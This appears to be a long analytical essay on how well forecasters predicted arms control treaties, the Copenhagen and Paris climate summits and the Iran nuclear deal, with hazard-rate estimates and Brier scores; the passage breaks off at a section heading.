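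### START I and the cuts of autumn 1991

START I took nine years to negotiate. Talks began in 1982, and documents from the National Security Archive show that Gorbachev wanted to sign in 1988, before Reagan left office. At their Malta summit in December 1989, Bush and Gorbachev set a deadline of June 1990. Some of Bush's arms control advisers expected a solid treaty to take at least another year and a half, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Bush Should Move Full Speed on Conventional Arms Limits, Slow on Nuclear*. The presidents signed it on 31 July 1991, thirteen months after their deadline and almost exactly at the advisers' earliest date. Leaders set deadlines partly to push their negotiators, so an official target date is weak evidence about when a treaty will be signed.

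The last step needed no negotiation. On 27 September 1991, a few weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Neither side signed anything or agreed to inspections. A forecaster who in August had given a 1% chance to a treaty on short-range nuclear weapons by the end of the year would have earned an excellent score, even though the two governments did most of what such a treaty would have required.

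### Whether anyone could have known

In 1987 and 1988 MacEachin's analysts at the CIA wrote that Gorbachev would seek arms control agreements to hold down defence spending, and in June 1988 they saw a good chance of a significant unilateral cut in that spending. Critics have nonetheless cited these years as proof that the CIA misread the Soviet Union, and a 1995 New York Times editorial accused it of mistaking an economic wreck for an economic power. MacEachin responds in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* with excerpts from 36 documents, many of them public from the start. The agency had reported a failing economy since the mid-1970s, and a panel of outside economists working for a congressional committee found it hard to believe that anyone could read those reports as describing a boom.

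MacEachin was defending his own office, and his later account seems slightly at odds with what he told Congress in 1988, but both can be true. His analysts foresaw that economic strain would push Gorbachev towards arms control, but not which concessions he would make or when. Knowing this much, a forecaster could justify raising the probability of a treaty from 5% to perhaps 20%, but not to 80%.

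He also argues that much of what followed depended on accidents. Konstantin Chernenko might have lived longer, and shortly before his death the US embassy in Moscow reported that Viktor Grishin, the city's party boss, had become the leading contender to replace him. A forecaster in early 1985 might have given a 50% chance that a reformer would take over, a 50% chance that a reformer would drop the package, and a 40% chance that Washington would then agree terms in time, which multiply to 10%. That may have been the right forecast, even though it would have looked foolish in December 1987.

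The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* goes further in the agency's defence and notes that a 1985 estimate rated Gorbachev's prospects over the next five years "mixed at best". Fischer is more critical, finding that the estimates often identified a development correctly but expected it too late, and that none covered Moscow's acceptance of a united Germany inside NATO. In at least one case, the agencies predicted too much change. In March 1988 they confidently predicted that the Soviet-backed government in Afghanistan would not survive the withdrawal of Soviet troops. It survived, and they admitted the mistake in a footnote the following year.

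Academics had no better record. In 1992 the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that theories of international relations had failed to forecast the end of the Cold War despite their claims to be scientific, and that their methods seemed to predict no better than the old-fashioned ones they were meant to replace. Singer, in *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*, agreed that the field had to examine its methods honestly. Other political scientists replied that a theory's predictions are conditional. For example, a theory of how a declining power behaves does not predict who will lead it. *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?* blames Western specialists in the Soviet system more than general theory. Gaddis had made forecasts of his own, and his chapter *How the Cold War Might End* (1992), subtitled "An Exercise in Faulty Prediction", urges historians who make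 predictions to keep track of how they turn out. Few people in this dispute had made forecasts precise enough to check.

### A test ban, the ozone layer and landmines

Three agreements from other periods also came faster than people expected. In May 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that he was not hopeful about a ban on nuclear tests. Talks had begun in 1958 and stuck on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. In July negotiators in Moscow set aside a ban on underground tests, which would have required inspectors, and agreed within ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. A treaty that also covered underground tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

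The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that well-informed observers had long thought such an agreement impossible. This is weaker evidence than a prediction from the time, because he was describing his own success. But governments had failed to agree on any limits in March 1985. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, announced its support for international limits. Formal talks on the protocol began that December and took nine months. Scientists did not firmly link the hole to CFCs until after the signing.

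The Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel landmines took fourteen months. In May 1996, a UN conference agreed only on modest restrictions. That October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. The Clinton administration preferred to negotiate a ban in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which included the largest military powers. In December 1997, 122 states signed in Ottawa, and the Geneva conference has never negotiated a ban. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the Ottawa treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it.

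### Adding the treaties that stalled

This list includes only agreements that succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how long negotiations take. Suppose 100 negotiations each have a 5% chance of success every year. After ten years, about 40 will have succeeded, taking about five years on average. Someone who studied only those 40 would expect a treaty to take five years, but the average wait across all 100 is twenty years.

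Efforts that stalled or ran late are less famous, but they are easy to find:

- **Fissile material cutoff.** In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and for much of the time since then Pakistan has blocked negotiations. There is no draft treaty under negotiation.
- **Biological weapons protocol.** From 1995 governments negotiated inspections for the 1972 convention, which has none. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. A working group that governments set up in 2022 was still discussing verification in 2025.
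- **Plastics treaty.** Governments agreed in 2022 to finish by the end of 2024. They missed that date, and another round in Geneva in August 2025 also failed, with oil producers resisting limits on how much plastic countries make. The session in February 2026 was only for electing officers.
- **Pandemic agreement.** The original deadline was May 2024, and governments adopted the text a year late. The annex that was still holding up signature in May 2026 concerns the sharing of samples of dangerous pathogens.

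The table combines both groups. It measures the time from the first formal talks or, for the cutoff, from the UN request, until signature, collapse or the last status given above.

| Negotiation | Began | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958 | Signed 1963 | 4.8 |
| Conventional forces in Europe | 1973 | Signed 1990 | 17.1 |
| INF Treaty | 1981 | Signed 1987 | 6.0 |
| START I | 1982 | Signed 1991 | 9.1 |
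| Montreal Protocol | 1986 | Signed 1987 | 0.8 |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | 1996 | Signed 1997 | 1.2 |
| Fissile material cutoff | 1993 | No negotiations | 33.0 |
| Biological weapons protocol | 1995 | Collapsed 2001 | 6.5 |
| Pandemic agreement | 2022 | Adopted, not open for signature | 4.2 |
| Plastics treaty | 2022 | No text | 3.2 |

Dividing the number of signatures by the years spent negotiating gives a rough hazard rate. The six successes took 39 years in total, which gives 15% a year. Counting the conventional forces talks only from 1989, which leaves out the failed talks before then, raises the rate to 25%. Counting all ten treaties, including the four that stalled, gives 7%. The implied chance of a treaty within ten years is 94% with the 1989 start, 80% for the successes alone and 52% for all ten, and these figures differ only because of the choice of what to count.

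Even 7% is probably too high for a treaty that someone has only proposed. Each of the ten cases had at least a formal mandate, and nobody keeps a list of treaties that never got that far. Ten hand-picked cases also can't establish a base rate, and adding two or three more stalled negotiations would lower the figure again. A sound estimate would need to include every negotiation that a given body had started, even the forgotten ones.

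Comparing the two groups suggests that some talks progressed because negotiators gave up part of what they wanted. The test ban negotiators stopped trying to ban underground tests, Gorbachev dropped his demand for a package deal, and the landmine campaign went ahead without the great powers. In Geneva, a single government could hold up the cutoff for decades. A consensus rule doesn't always prevent agreement, since the conventional forces treaty also needed the consent of every member of both alliances. But two rivals can't follow the landmine campaign and go ahead without the states that object, because either of them can stop a treaty by refusing to sign.

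## The climate summits in Copenhagen and Paris

UN climate conferences also work by consensus, and nearly every government takes part. Governments have twice tried to agree on a global successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required only industrialised countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The first attempt failed in Copenhagen in December 2009, and the second succeeded in Paris six years later. Negotiators, scholars and carbon traders published what they expected of both summits, but few gave a probability.

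### Expectations before Copenhagen

In December 2007, governments meeting in Bali gave themselves two years to reach a deal. Each year Point Carbon, a firm that analysed carbon markets, asked people in its field whether Copenhagen would produce a global agreement committing countries to further emission cuts. According to its report *Carbon 2009* (2009), 71% said yes in both 2007 and 2008. By early 2009, after a year of slow talks and a financial crisis, 59% said yes, 25% said no and 16% were unsure. No such agreement emerged, so 70% of those with an opinion were wrong. About two-fifths of the respondents traded or held carbon credits, which gave many of them a financial interest in a deal. Of the respondents, 81% also expected a mandatory US federal cap-and-trade scheme (a limit on emissions with tradable permits) by 2015, but Congress has never passed one.

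In September 2009 the German economic research institute ZEW asked carbon market experts a similar question. *From Kyoto to Copenhagen* (2009) reports that 55% believed an agreement could be reached and 42% doubted it. Like the poll of scholars on Ukraine, the survey did not ask for probabilities, so it has no Brier score.

Hopes for a treaty fell during the autumn. The draft text had grown to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets marking disagreements, according to the *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) from IISD, a Canadian institute that reports on UN negotiations. On 15 November, three weeks before the opening, President Obama and other leaders at a summit in Singapore supported putting off a binding pact (DW, 2009). Scientific American's *Climate Treaty Delayed Past Copenhagen Meeting* describes the Danish prime minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen's proposal for a political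 declaration in Copenhagen and a legally binding treaty later. After the Singapore summit, it took little skill to forecast that Copenhagen would not produce a treaty. Ten days after the summit, in Miller (2009), *Experts Sound Off on U.S. Role, Expectations for Copenhagen*, the energy policy specialist Paul Bledsoe correctly expected a political deal from which governments might later build a treaty.

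Much of the other commentary can't be scored. Yvo de Boer, the UN's chief climate official, said he had "no doubt" that the conference would "yield a success". Hewitt's *Betting on Copenhagen* quotes him and bets on a "lasting, robust, smart and eminently realizable set of agreements". De Boer did name three aims: written emission targets for industrialised countries, a clear role for developing countries, and specific sums of money. The conference partly achieved each of them, so he could have claimed to be partly right.

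Two scholars who used computer models of bargaining did better. By August, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, had forecast that the summit would fail (Grist, *The computer has spoken*, 2009). Frans Stokman, a Dutch sociologist, named two issues that would block a comprehensive agreement: whether the new treaty would extend the Kyoto Protocol, and whether developing countries would have to make cuts that others could verify. *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016) describes both forecasts. Stokman and Bueno de Mesquita co-wrote it, so they are reporting their own successes, but IISD's account of the conference supports them. Developing countries held up the talks over Kyoto's future, and verification was one of the main obstacles.

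### Betting on the outcome

Intrade, an Irish prediction market, opened contracts in late 2007 on which countries would join a post-Kyoto agreement and how strict their targets would be. Economists at the London School of Economics helped design them (VoxEU's *Climate change negotiations PLC?*). The contracts could have provided two years of daily probabilities, but hardly anyone traded them (Betz's *The Copenhagen Prediction Market (COPPM)* (2011)). The bookmaker Paddy Power used the Copenhagen summit to offer bets on the polar bear population (The World's *Polar bears face stark odds, says bookmaker Paddy Power PLC* (2009)).

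In July 2009, Intrade traders gave a US cap-and-trade scheme a 20% chance by the end of that year and a 50% chance by the end of 2010. This mattered for Copenhagen because US negotiators were considering only a provisional target that depended on legislation. Congress passed no cap-and-trade law, so the forecasts earned Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.25. Legal Planet's *Cap-and-Trade* (2009) pointed out that the contract did not specify whether a regulation would count or only a law, or whether the scheme had to be operating. Read literally, its terms might already have been met, because a scheme covering ten states had started that January.

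Regina Betz, an economist in Australia, ran a play-money market with traders recruited at the conference. It covered 17 questions. She lists results for 15 of them, and the option with the highest final price was right in eight. The traders correctly expected the conference to set no deadline for a binding treaty and India to refuse a binding commitment.

Wording contributed to at least two of the seven errors. On the temperature goal, the abbreviation for one option led traders to confuse "2 degrees or more" with the familiar 2°C target. On aid to developing countries for 2010 to 2012, they favoured $10–14 billion a year, but the organisers ruled that the answer was less than $10 billion. The leaders had promised a sum "approaching" $30 billion over the three years, so the forecast missed very narrowly. Betz concluded that many of the questions had no clear-cut outcome, and that organisers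 should consult experts and publish how they decide outcomes.

### The conference "takes note"

About 115 heads of state and government came to Copenhagen. Late on 18 December, a group of them agreed on a short text, the Copenhagen Accord, and Obama announced it before flying home. Many delegates first read about it on the internet. The Accord included a goal of limiting warming to 2°C and promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. It invited countries to submit their own emission pledges but did not require any of them to cut emissions.

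The closing session lasted nearly 13 hours. Most governments wanted to adopt the Copenhagen Accord, but a few, led by Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua, objected that a small group had negotiated it in secret. The conference agreed only to "take note" of it. Most of the press had already reported that the leaders had reached a deal, so a prediction market that relied on news reports could have paid out for an agreement that the conference did not adopt.

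The failure at Copenhagen made some people pessimistic about any treaty. In Scientific American's *Game Theory* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita said governments would probably never conclude a major treaty to cut greenhouse gases, and that any such treaty wouldn't work. Peter Wood, an Australian mathematician, thought one was possible by December 2011, but it came four years later, in 2015. In FinanceAsia's *Cloudy outlook for carbon markets*, Point Carbon's chief executive suggested that countries might present their own policies for review without any international body to enforce them, which is close to what Paris adopted.

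### What experts and models expected of Paris

In 2011 governments began a new round of talks with a 2015 deadline. Sprinz and colleagues organised the most careful forecast of the result. They divided the negotiation into 13 issues and gave each a scale from 0 to 100. On legal form, for example, 0 meant no binding agreement, 50 a binding agreement that required each country to have a non-binding target, 70 the same plus compulsory reporting, and 100 binding national targets. In September 2015, 38 experts, a quarter of them negotiators, marked the outcome they expected on each scale. Stokman and Bueno de Mesquita ran their models on the countries' known positions. All the forecasts were public before the summit opened.

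Kallbekken and Sælen (2015) published the experts' answers in a research note, also called *Predicting Paris*. Two-thirds of the experts chose 70 for legal form, the value the researchers later gave the treaty. The experts did worse on long-term ambition. More than a third expected no emissions goal for 2100, and another quarter expected only a vague one, but the treaty set a goal of balancing emissions with removals in the second half of the century. Half expected a non-binding principle that each new pledge should go further than the last, but the researchers judged the adopted version to be binding.

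The table gives the average distance between forecast and outcome. The "50 on every issue" row is calculated from the study's outcomes but isn't in the study. It shows how well someone who knew nothing about climate policy could have done.

| Forecast | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 |
| Exchange Model (Stokman), trades within related issues | 18.6 |
| 50 on every issue | 18.8 |
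| Predictioneer's Game (Bueno de Mesquita) | 19.5 |
| Individual experts, on average | 20.8 |
| Exchange Model, trades across all issues | 24.4 |

Neither model was clearly more accurate than the uninformed forecast, and Sprinz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the models. The Exchange Model assumes that countries give way on one issue in return for support on another, while the Predictioneer's Game treats each issue separately and allows for threats.

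The main finding was that on all 13 issues, the error of the experts' average forecast was smaller than the average error of the individual experts. Mathematically, it could not have been larger, but the size of the gap shows that experts missed in both directions and that their mistakes partly cancelled out. This is a reason to prefer a crowd forecast to that of a randomly chosen specialist.

Forecasts from the Predictioneer's Game were also overconfident. A third *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita 2015) gave a 95% range for each forecast, but the outcome fell within that range on only three of the nine issues covering national obligations, adaptation and money. It forecast that governments would promise roughly $175–375 billion a year in climate finance, and Paris kept $100 billion as a minimum. In the later paper, Sprinz and colleagues repeat a claim that the model and its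 predecessors have been right more than 90% of the time, but on Paris the model came within ten points of the outcome on four of 13 issues. However, its designers intended it for single actors rather than groups of countries, and Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita called their 2015 study a feasibility test.

The experts' survey had no question about whether governments would reach an agreement, so its answers forecast only what a deal would contain if governments reached one. The 13 issues also left out the temperature goal. In Copenhagen, small island states had demanded a limit of 1.5°C but won only a mention of it in plans for a future review. The Paris text commits governments to holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and none of these forecasts covered that result.

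### Why Paris was easier to foresee

By 1 October 2015, two months before the Paris summit, 147 governments had submitted national pledges. Forecasters could therefore look up most of the targets beforehand, and negotiators mainly had to agree on the rules around them. In Copenhagen, leaders had tried to settle how much each country would cut at the summit itself.

The US and China, the two largest emitters, had also settled much of their dispute. In November 2014 Obama and President Xi Jinping jointly announced targets of a 26–28% cut in US emissions from 2005 levels by 2025 and a peak in Chinese emissions around 2030. They issued another joint statement in September 2015.

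The design also avoided a vote in the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. The United States had signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Obama's negotiators therefore wanted an agreement that he could join on his own authority, which ruled out binding emission targets. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of negotiation, in which a negotiator bargains with foreign governments and domestic politicians at once, a two-level game. On the last day, US officials noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" rather than "should" take the lead with economy-wide targets, which would have made the targets binding. The French hosts corrected it as a technical error. If another government had insisted on "shall", the summit might have failed in its final hours.

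Even so, success in Paris was not obvious beforehand. Five days before the summit opened, *Good COP, bad COP* (Le Roux and Melvin, 2015) reported that observers saw reason for hope but that the word "Copenhagen" could still unnerve negotiators.

### What counts as success

Unusual Predictions' *Paris Climate Deal Binding* (2015), posted on 26 November, is one of the few numerical forecasts of the Paris summit. It gave a 20% chance that the summit would produce a legally binding agreement that included the United States, because the blogger thought US opposition to a binding treaty was too strong. The rules for judging the forecast did not require the deal to be approved by every country or by any legislature.

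The Paris Agreement is a treaty under international law, and the United States joined it, but its national targets are not binding. If the question was about the treaty, the answer is "yes" and the forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 and a log score of 1.61. If the question was about the targets, the answer is "no" and the scores are 0.04 and 0.22. The forecast's wording favours "yes", but the blogger's reasoning was about the kind of commitment that the United States did avoid.

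The same problem affects any general forecast that a summit will "succeed":

| Test of success | Copenhagen | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders or ministers settled a text | Yes | Yes |
| The conference adopted it | No | Yes |
| It was a legally binding treaty | No | Yes |
| It set binding national emission targets | No | No |
| The pledges were enough to keep warming below 2°C | No | No |

A forecaster who gave Paris an 80% chance of success did well by the first three tests and badly by the last two. Specialists also disagreed about what Paris had decided. Sprinz and colleagues asked twelve experts to score the adopted text, and the six who did so differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues. The researchers then scored it themselves, so the errors in the earlier table depend partly on their reading of the text. One negotiator told them that governments spent much of their next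 meeting, in May 2016, working out what they had agreed.

Opinions of success also vary with a person's role. Dannenberg, Zitzelsberger and Tavoni (2017) surveyed 656 people involved in international climate policy for *Climate negotiators' and scientists' assessments of the climate negotiations*. The respondents were pessimistic about voluntary pledges but more optimistic about the negotiations in general, and those most involved tended to be the most optimistic. The researchers think that taking part changes people's views and that optimists are more likely to stay. The survey measured opinions of the process rather than forecasts of a dated event, so its accuracy can't be scored. But it suggests that negotiators polled on whether their own talks will succeed would lean towards "yes".

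### After adoption

The Paris Agreement needed ratification by at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of global emissions. Precedent suggested this would take years, since the 1992 climate convention had taken almost two years to enter into force and the Kyoto Protocol more than seven. Governments had planned for the new agreement to apply from 2020, but it entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption. China and the United States, which together accounted for about 38% of the emissions counted toward the threshold, had both joined that September. A forecaster relying on the two precedents would have missed that the agreement's legal design sped up the process by letting Obama join without waiting for the Senate.

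Governments took longer to complete the rules. They adopted most of them in 2018 and finished in November 2021, six years after Paris. As late as August 2021, Good Judgment Open's *Will the 26th UN Climate Change Conference of the Parties (COP26) announce...?* (2021) asked whether they would finish that November.

The absence of a Senate vote also made the agreement easy to leave. On 1 June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw. A country can give notice only after the agreement has been in force for three years, and the notice takes effect a year later. Forecasters could therefore calculate the earliest exit date, 4 November 2020, which was the day after the next presidential election. The United States left on that date. A question on whether it would "withdraw" in 2017 could have resolved "yes" if an announcement counted and "no" if only a legal exit did.

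President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, with effect from 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the first day of his second term, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. This withdrawal took only a year because the three-year restriction had expired. All three reversals followed a change of president, and each new president had promised the change while campaigning. Forecasting US membership therefore mostly meant forecasting elections, for which there are polls and a long record. For example, if the Democrats have a 50% chance of winning the presidency in 2028, and a Democratic president would have a 90% chance of rejoining within a year, the chance of US membership at the end of 2029 is about 45%, or slightly more if a Republican might rejoin too.

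In January 2026 Trump also announced that the United States would leave the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

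## The Iran nuclear deal

US participation in the nuclear deal with Iran, like US membership of the Paris Agreement, depended on who was president. Iran had been enriching uranium, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need a few per cent, and a bomb needs about 90%. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit enrichment to 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the other governments lifted sanctions. Many forecast questions call the agreement the JCPOA, short for Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

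Specialists were good at predicting missed deadlines in the negotiations, but hardly anyone seems to have published a probability that the negotiators would reach an agreement. Forecasts of whether the agreement would last were accurate only a few weeks or months ahead.

| Date | Event | Forecasts beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Interim deal | – |
| July and November 2014 | Negotiators miss two deadlines | Six of seven experts foresaw the November miss |
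| April 2015 | Framework announced in Lausanne | – |
| July 2015 | Final agreement | – |
| September–October 2015 | Congress fails to block the deal and Iran's parliament approves it | 91% and 96% |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves | In January, one firm expected the deal to survive the year |
| September 2018 | No other party has left | 1% chance that one would |
| December 2021 | The United States has not rejoined | 56%, 20% and 0% chances of a return |
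| June 2025 | Israel and then the United States bomb Iran | 54% chance of an Israeli strike before November |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return | In 2023, a 3% chance of this by the end of 2024 |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel start a war with Iran | 17.5% market price for a US strike, four days earlier |
| June 2026 | US–Iran memorandum, without nuclear terms | 54% market price in May for a nuclear deal by the end of the year |

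### Missed deadlines

The interim deal of November 2013 froze parts of Iran's programme and eased some sanctions while the parties negotiated a full agreement. They set a deadline of 20 July 2014, then moved it to 24 November. Five days before the second deadline, DW's *Iran nuclear talks headed for overtime, predict experts* (2014) asked seven specialists what would happen. Six did not expect a final agreement in time. The seventh, Oliver Thränert of ETH Zurich, thought the delegations would sign a document "at the final hour", because every government involved wanted a success.

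The negotiators gave themselves another seven months. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group had said they would probably continue because both sides preferred the interim deal to the alternatives, though neither was fully happy with it. The experts were less accurate on the details. One expected an extension of two months, but the final agreement took nearly eight. Three others thought the parties might settle the outlines that week, but the parties did not announce any until Lausanne.

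The negotiators missed four deadlines, the third by two days and the fourth by two weeks. Someone who always predicted a delay would have been right every time without knowing whether a deal was coming. In June 2015, a forecast of no deal would have been right for 30 June but wrong for 31 July.

### Reaching and approving a deal

Forecasters outside government lacked some of the best evidence that a deal was possible. The *Methodological Appendix* listing questions from the ACE tournament includes two on whether the United States and Iran would begin official nuclear talks, one by April 2012 and the other by April 2013. US and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in March 2013, but the press did not report the meeting until that November, after the interim deal became public. Anyone resolving the 2013 question from news reports would have had to answer "no".

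After the final agreement, Congress had 60 days to review the deal. In Good Judgment Open's *Will Congress pass a resolution disapproving the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action?* (2015), 148 forecasters ended on a 91% chance that it would not pass one, and it didn't. They gave 4% to Congress passing a resolution that President Obama would successfully veto and 5% to it passing one that would become law. The second outcome should have been much less likely than the first, because Obama had promised a veto and by 2 September enough senators supported him to sustain it.

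In Good Judgment Open's *Will the Iranian Parliament approve the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), 145 forecasters ended on a 96% chance of approval. The parliament approved the deal on 13 October, which gives a Brier score of 0.0016. This near-perfect score is weak evidence of skill because Iran's supreme leader had ordered the vote, which made it more like the European Union approvals in the ACE tournament than an agreement between rivals.

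### What scholars expected

On 6 and 7 April 2015, days after the Lausanne framework was announced, the TRIP project polled 921 international relations scholars (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2015, *TRIP Snap Poll V*). The questionnaire described the framework as an agreement "signed by Iran", although nobody had signed anything and the final text was three months away.

| What scholars expected | Share | What had happened |
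|---|---|---|
| Iran would fully comply on inspections | 64% | It had complied by May 2018 |
| Iran would fully comply on enrichment limits | 60% | It had complied by May 2018, but broke them from 2019 |
| Iran would ship out its spent nuclear fuel | 43% | Untested, since the reactor mainly concerned never ran |
| Iran would fully comply with none of these | 10% | Wrong up to May 2018 |
| The deal would make the region more stable | 70% | No agreed measure |
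| A US withdrawal would make a renewed weapons programme more likely | 85% | Iran later enriched to 60%, but experts disagree about whether it sought a weapon |

The majority was right about compliance for as long as the United States stayed in. In March 2018 the US State Department itself said that Iran was living up to the deal, according to PolitiFact. On the day of the US exit, Kliment, in *Trump Dishes on the Iran Deal*, noted that inspectors thought Iran had kept its commitments. (In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected it.)

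Even so, like TRIP's poll on Ukraine, this one had no probabilities or deadlines, so nobody can score it properly. "Iran will fully comply with the enrichment limits" was true until 2019 and false after that, so both the 60% and the doubters can claim to have been right. In *TRIP Snap Poll IV* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues 2015), 77% of the scholars had also said a month earlier that a deal allowing some enrichment would help US security on balance.

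Approval and expectation seem to have moved together. Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues found in *Snap Poll* that 57% of scholars in April thought the deal gave inspectors enough ability to monitor Iran, and nearly 80% did by the end of September. The share rose from 60% to 91% among liberals and from 30% to 42% among conservatives. The share of conservatives who rejected the idea also rose, from 45% to 52%. The details of the final agreement had persuaded many of the undecided, but in opposite directions, and the gap between liberals and conservatives widened from 30 points to 49.

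The deal ended because the US withdrew. TRIP's April poll asked what a unilateral US withdrawal would do to Iran's weapons programme, but not how likely a withdrawal was. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had already written an open letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the agreement at a stroke. A scholar who gave the Republicans a 50% chance of winning in 2016, and a Republican president a 50% chance of leaving the deal, would have put the chance of a US exit at 25%.

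### Supporters against opponents

The debate over the deal consisted largely of competing predictions, and in 2015 Tetlock and Peter Scoblic, a writer on national security, proposed testing them. In a New York Times essay, reposted in *Tetlock on the power of precise predictions to counter political polarization*, they complained that most of the claims were too vague to check. Former Vice President Dick Cheney, for example, had said the deal "will lead to a nuclear-armed Iran" without saying when. Tetlock and Scoblic wanted each side to forecast specific events, which would show who was more accurate. This might also bring the two sides closer, because people who expect their forecasts to be scored tend to make more modest ones.

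Two of the three questions they suggested show how much the wording matters. The first was whether Iran would export or dilute its low-enriched uranium above the 300 kg limit by the day the deal took effect, and Iran shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia in December 2015. The second was whether the IAEA would report that month that Iran had adequately resolved concerns about its past weapons work. The IAEA found that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, with some work continuing until 2009, and its board then closed the inquiry. This question was harder to answer because supporters of the deal could say the concerns had been resolved, while opponents could say they had been confirmed.

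Good Judgment Open asked a version of the third question, whether any dispute over inspectors' access would go to the deal's Joint Commission. The 198 forecasters on *Will any disputes over IAEA access to Iranian sites be referred* (2016) ended at 0%, and no dispute had gone to the commission by the July 2017 deadline.

The tournament was Good Judgment Open's *Polarization v. Prediction*, which closed in October 2016. Participants filled in a questionnaire about the deal, proposed questions and made forecasts. The organisers planned to compare the accuracy of the two camps and see whether forecasting moderated people's opinions. Good Judgment Open's account gives no results, and there seems to be no published comparison of the camps.

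Several things made a useful result unlikely. The participants' average approval of the deal was 85 out of 100 in Good Judgment Open's *(Opinion) Do you approve or disapprove of the Iranian nuclear deal?* (2016), which did not reflect the national debate, so there may have been too few opponents for a fair contest. Many of the forecast questions also did little to distinguish supporters from opponents. For example, the site asked whether, by October 2016, the United States would open a consulate or embassy in Iran, or remove Iran from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. Neither happened, and a supporter and an opponent could both have put the chance at 2%. Finally, the challenge closed three weeks before the election that decided the deal's future.

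The crowd forecast one question badly, Good Judgment Open's *When will Iran next launch a ballistic missile?* (2015). It opened on 3 November 2015, and 197 forecasters gave a 6% chance of a launch before March 2016 and a 75% chance of none before July. Iran reportedly tested a missile on 21 November, the day the question closed, so the 6% forecast received a Brier score of 0.88 and a log score of 2.8. The deal did not limit missiles, and critics who expected the tests to continue forecast this better than the crowd.

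Later research supports part of Tetlock and Scoblic's idea. According to *Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, Mellers and colleagues showed in 2019 that taking part in tournaments can reduce polarisation and make people judge their political opponents more charitably. That finding is about tournaments in general, and it remains unclear which side understood Iran better.

### The US exit

US law made the deal unusually easy to end. IHS Markit's *Iranian nuclear agreement at risk* explains that Congress had never repealed its sanctions, so the president had to waive them every 120 to 180 days. A president who did nothing would have broken the agreement. A forecast of "no change" is therefore ambiguous, because the deal would continue only if the president kept renewing the waivers.

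Most analysts correctly identified which country would leave the deal. In August 2017, Jim Walsh, a security researcher at MIT, told The Globe Post (2017) that the United States was more likely to withdraw than Iran. He expected Iran to let the United States withdraw and then blame it. He noted that Trump had ignored his advisers in leaving the Paris Agreement and might do so again.

The date was harder to predict. IHS Markit, a consultancy, thought that deadlock in Congress would make Trump more likely to renew the waivers in January 2018, and he did renew them. The geopolitical forecasting firm Stratfor had predicted that the deal would survive 2018. It wrote in *U.S., Iran* (2018) that the January renewal "confirms that forecast", even though more than eleven months of the year remained and Trump had promised not to renew the waivers again. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal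 on 8 May. Stratfor could still argue that its forecast was right, because the other parties formally stayed in the deal through December.

By the eve of the US exit, it was easy to forecast. Sinclaire (2018), in *A presidential announcement on the Iran deal, via Twitter*, noted that observers widely expected Trump to reimpose sanctions. But Blanc (2018), in *Trump’s Iran Deal Decision*, warned against treating the deal's end as inevitable and called the range of possible outcomes "very wide". Trump had renewed the waivers three times, so the rule used earlier for events that have not yet happened would have given a one-in-five chance of an exit at the fourth decision, but his promise justified a much higher figure.

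The more useful forecasts concerned the other parties. The Soufan Center's *Iran Deal Pullout Likely* (2018) correctly predicted that Russia, China and the Europeans would try to keep the agreement running and that Iran would not leave at once. Nephew's *Trump and the End of the Iran Deal* (2018) said Iran would probably restart its nuclear programme if the United States stopped waiving sanctions. Iran did, but only after staying within the deal's limits for about a year.

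In Metaculus' *Before 8 September 2018, will any of the remaining signatories*, 103 forecasters ended on a 1% chance that another party would announce its withdrawal within four months of the US exit. None did. The final 1% makes the forecast look more confident than it was for much of the time. On Metaculus' baseline score, which is averaged over the life of the question, always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The crowd scored 87, roughly what a constant forecast of 9% would have scored.

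### Would the United States return?

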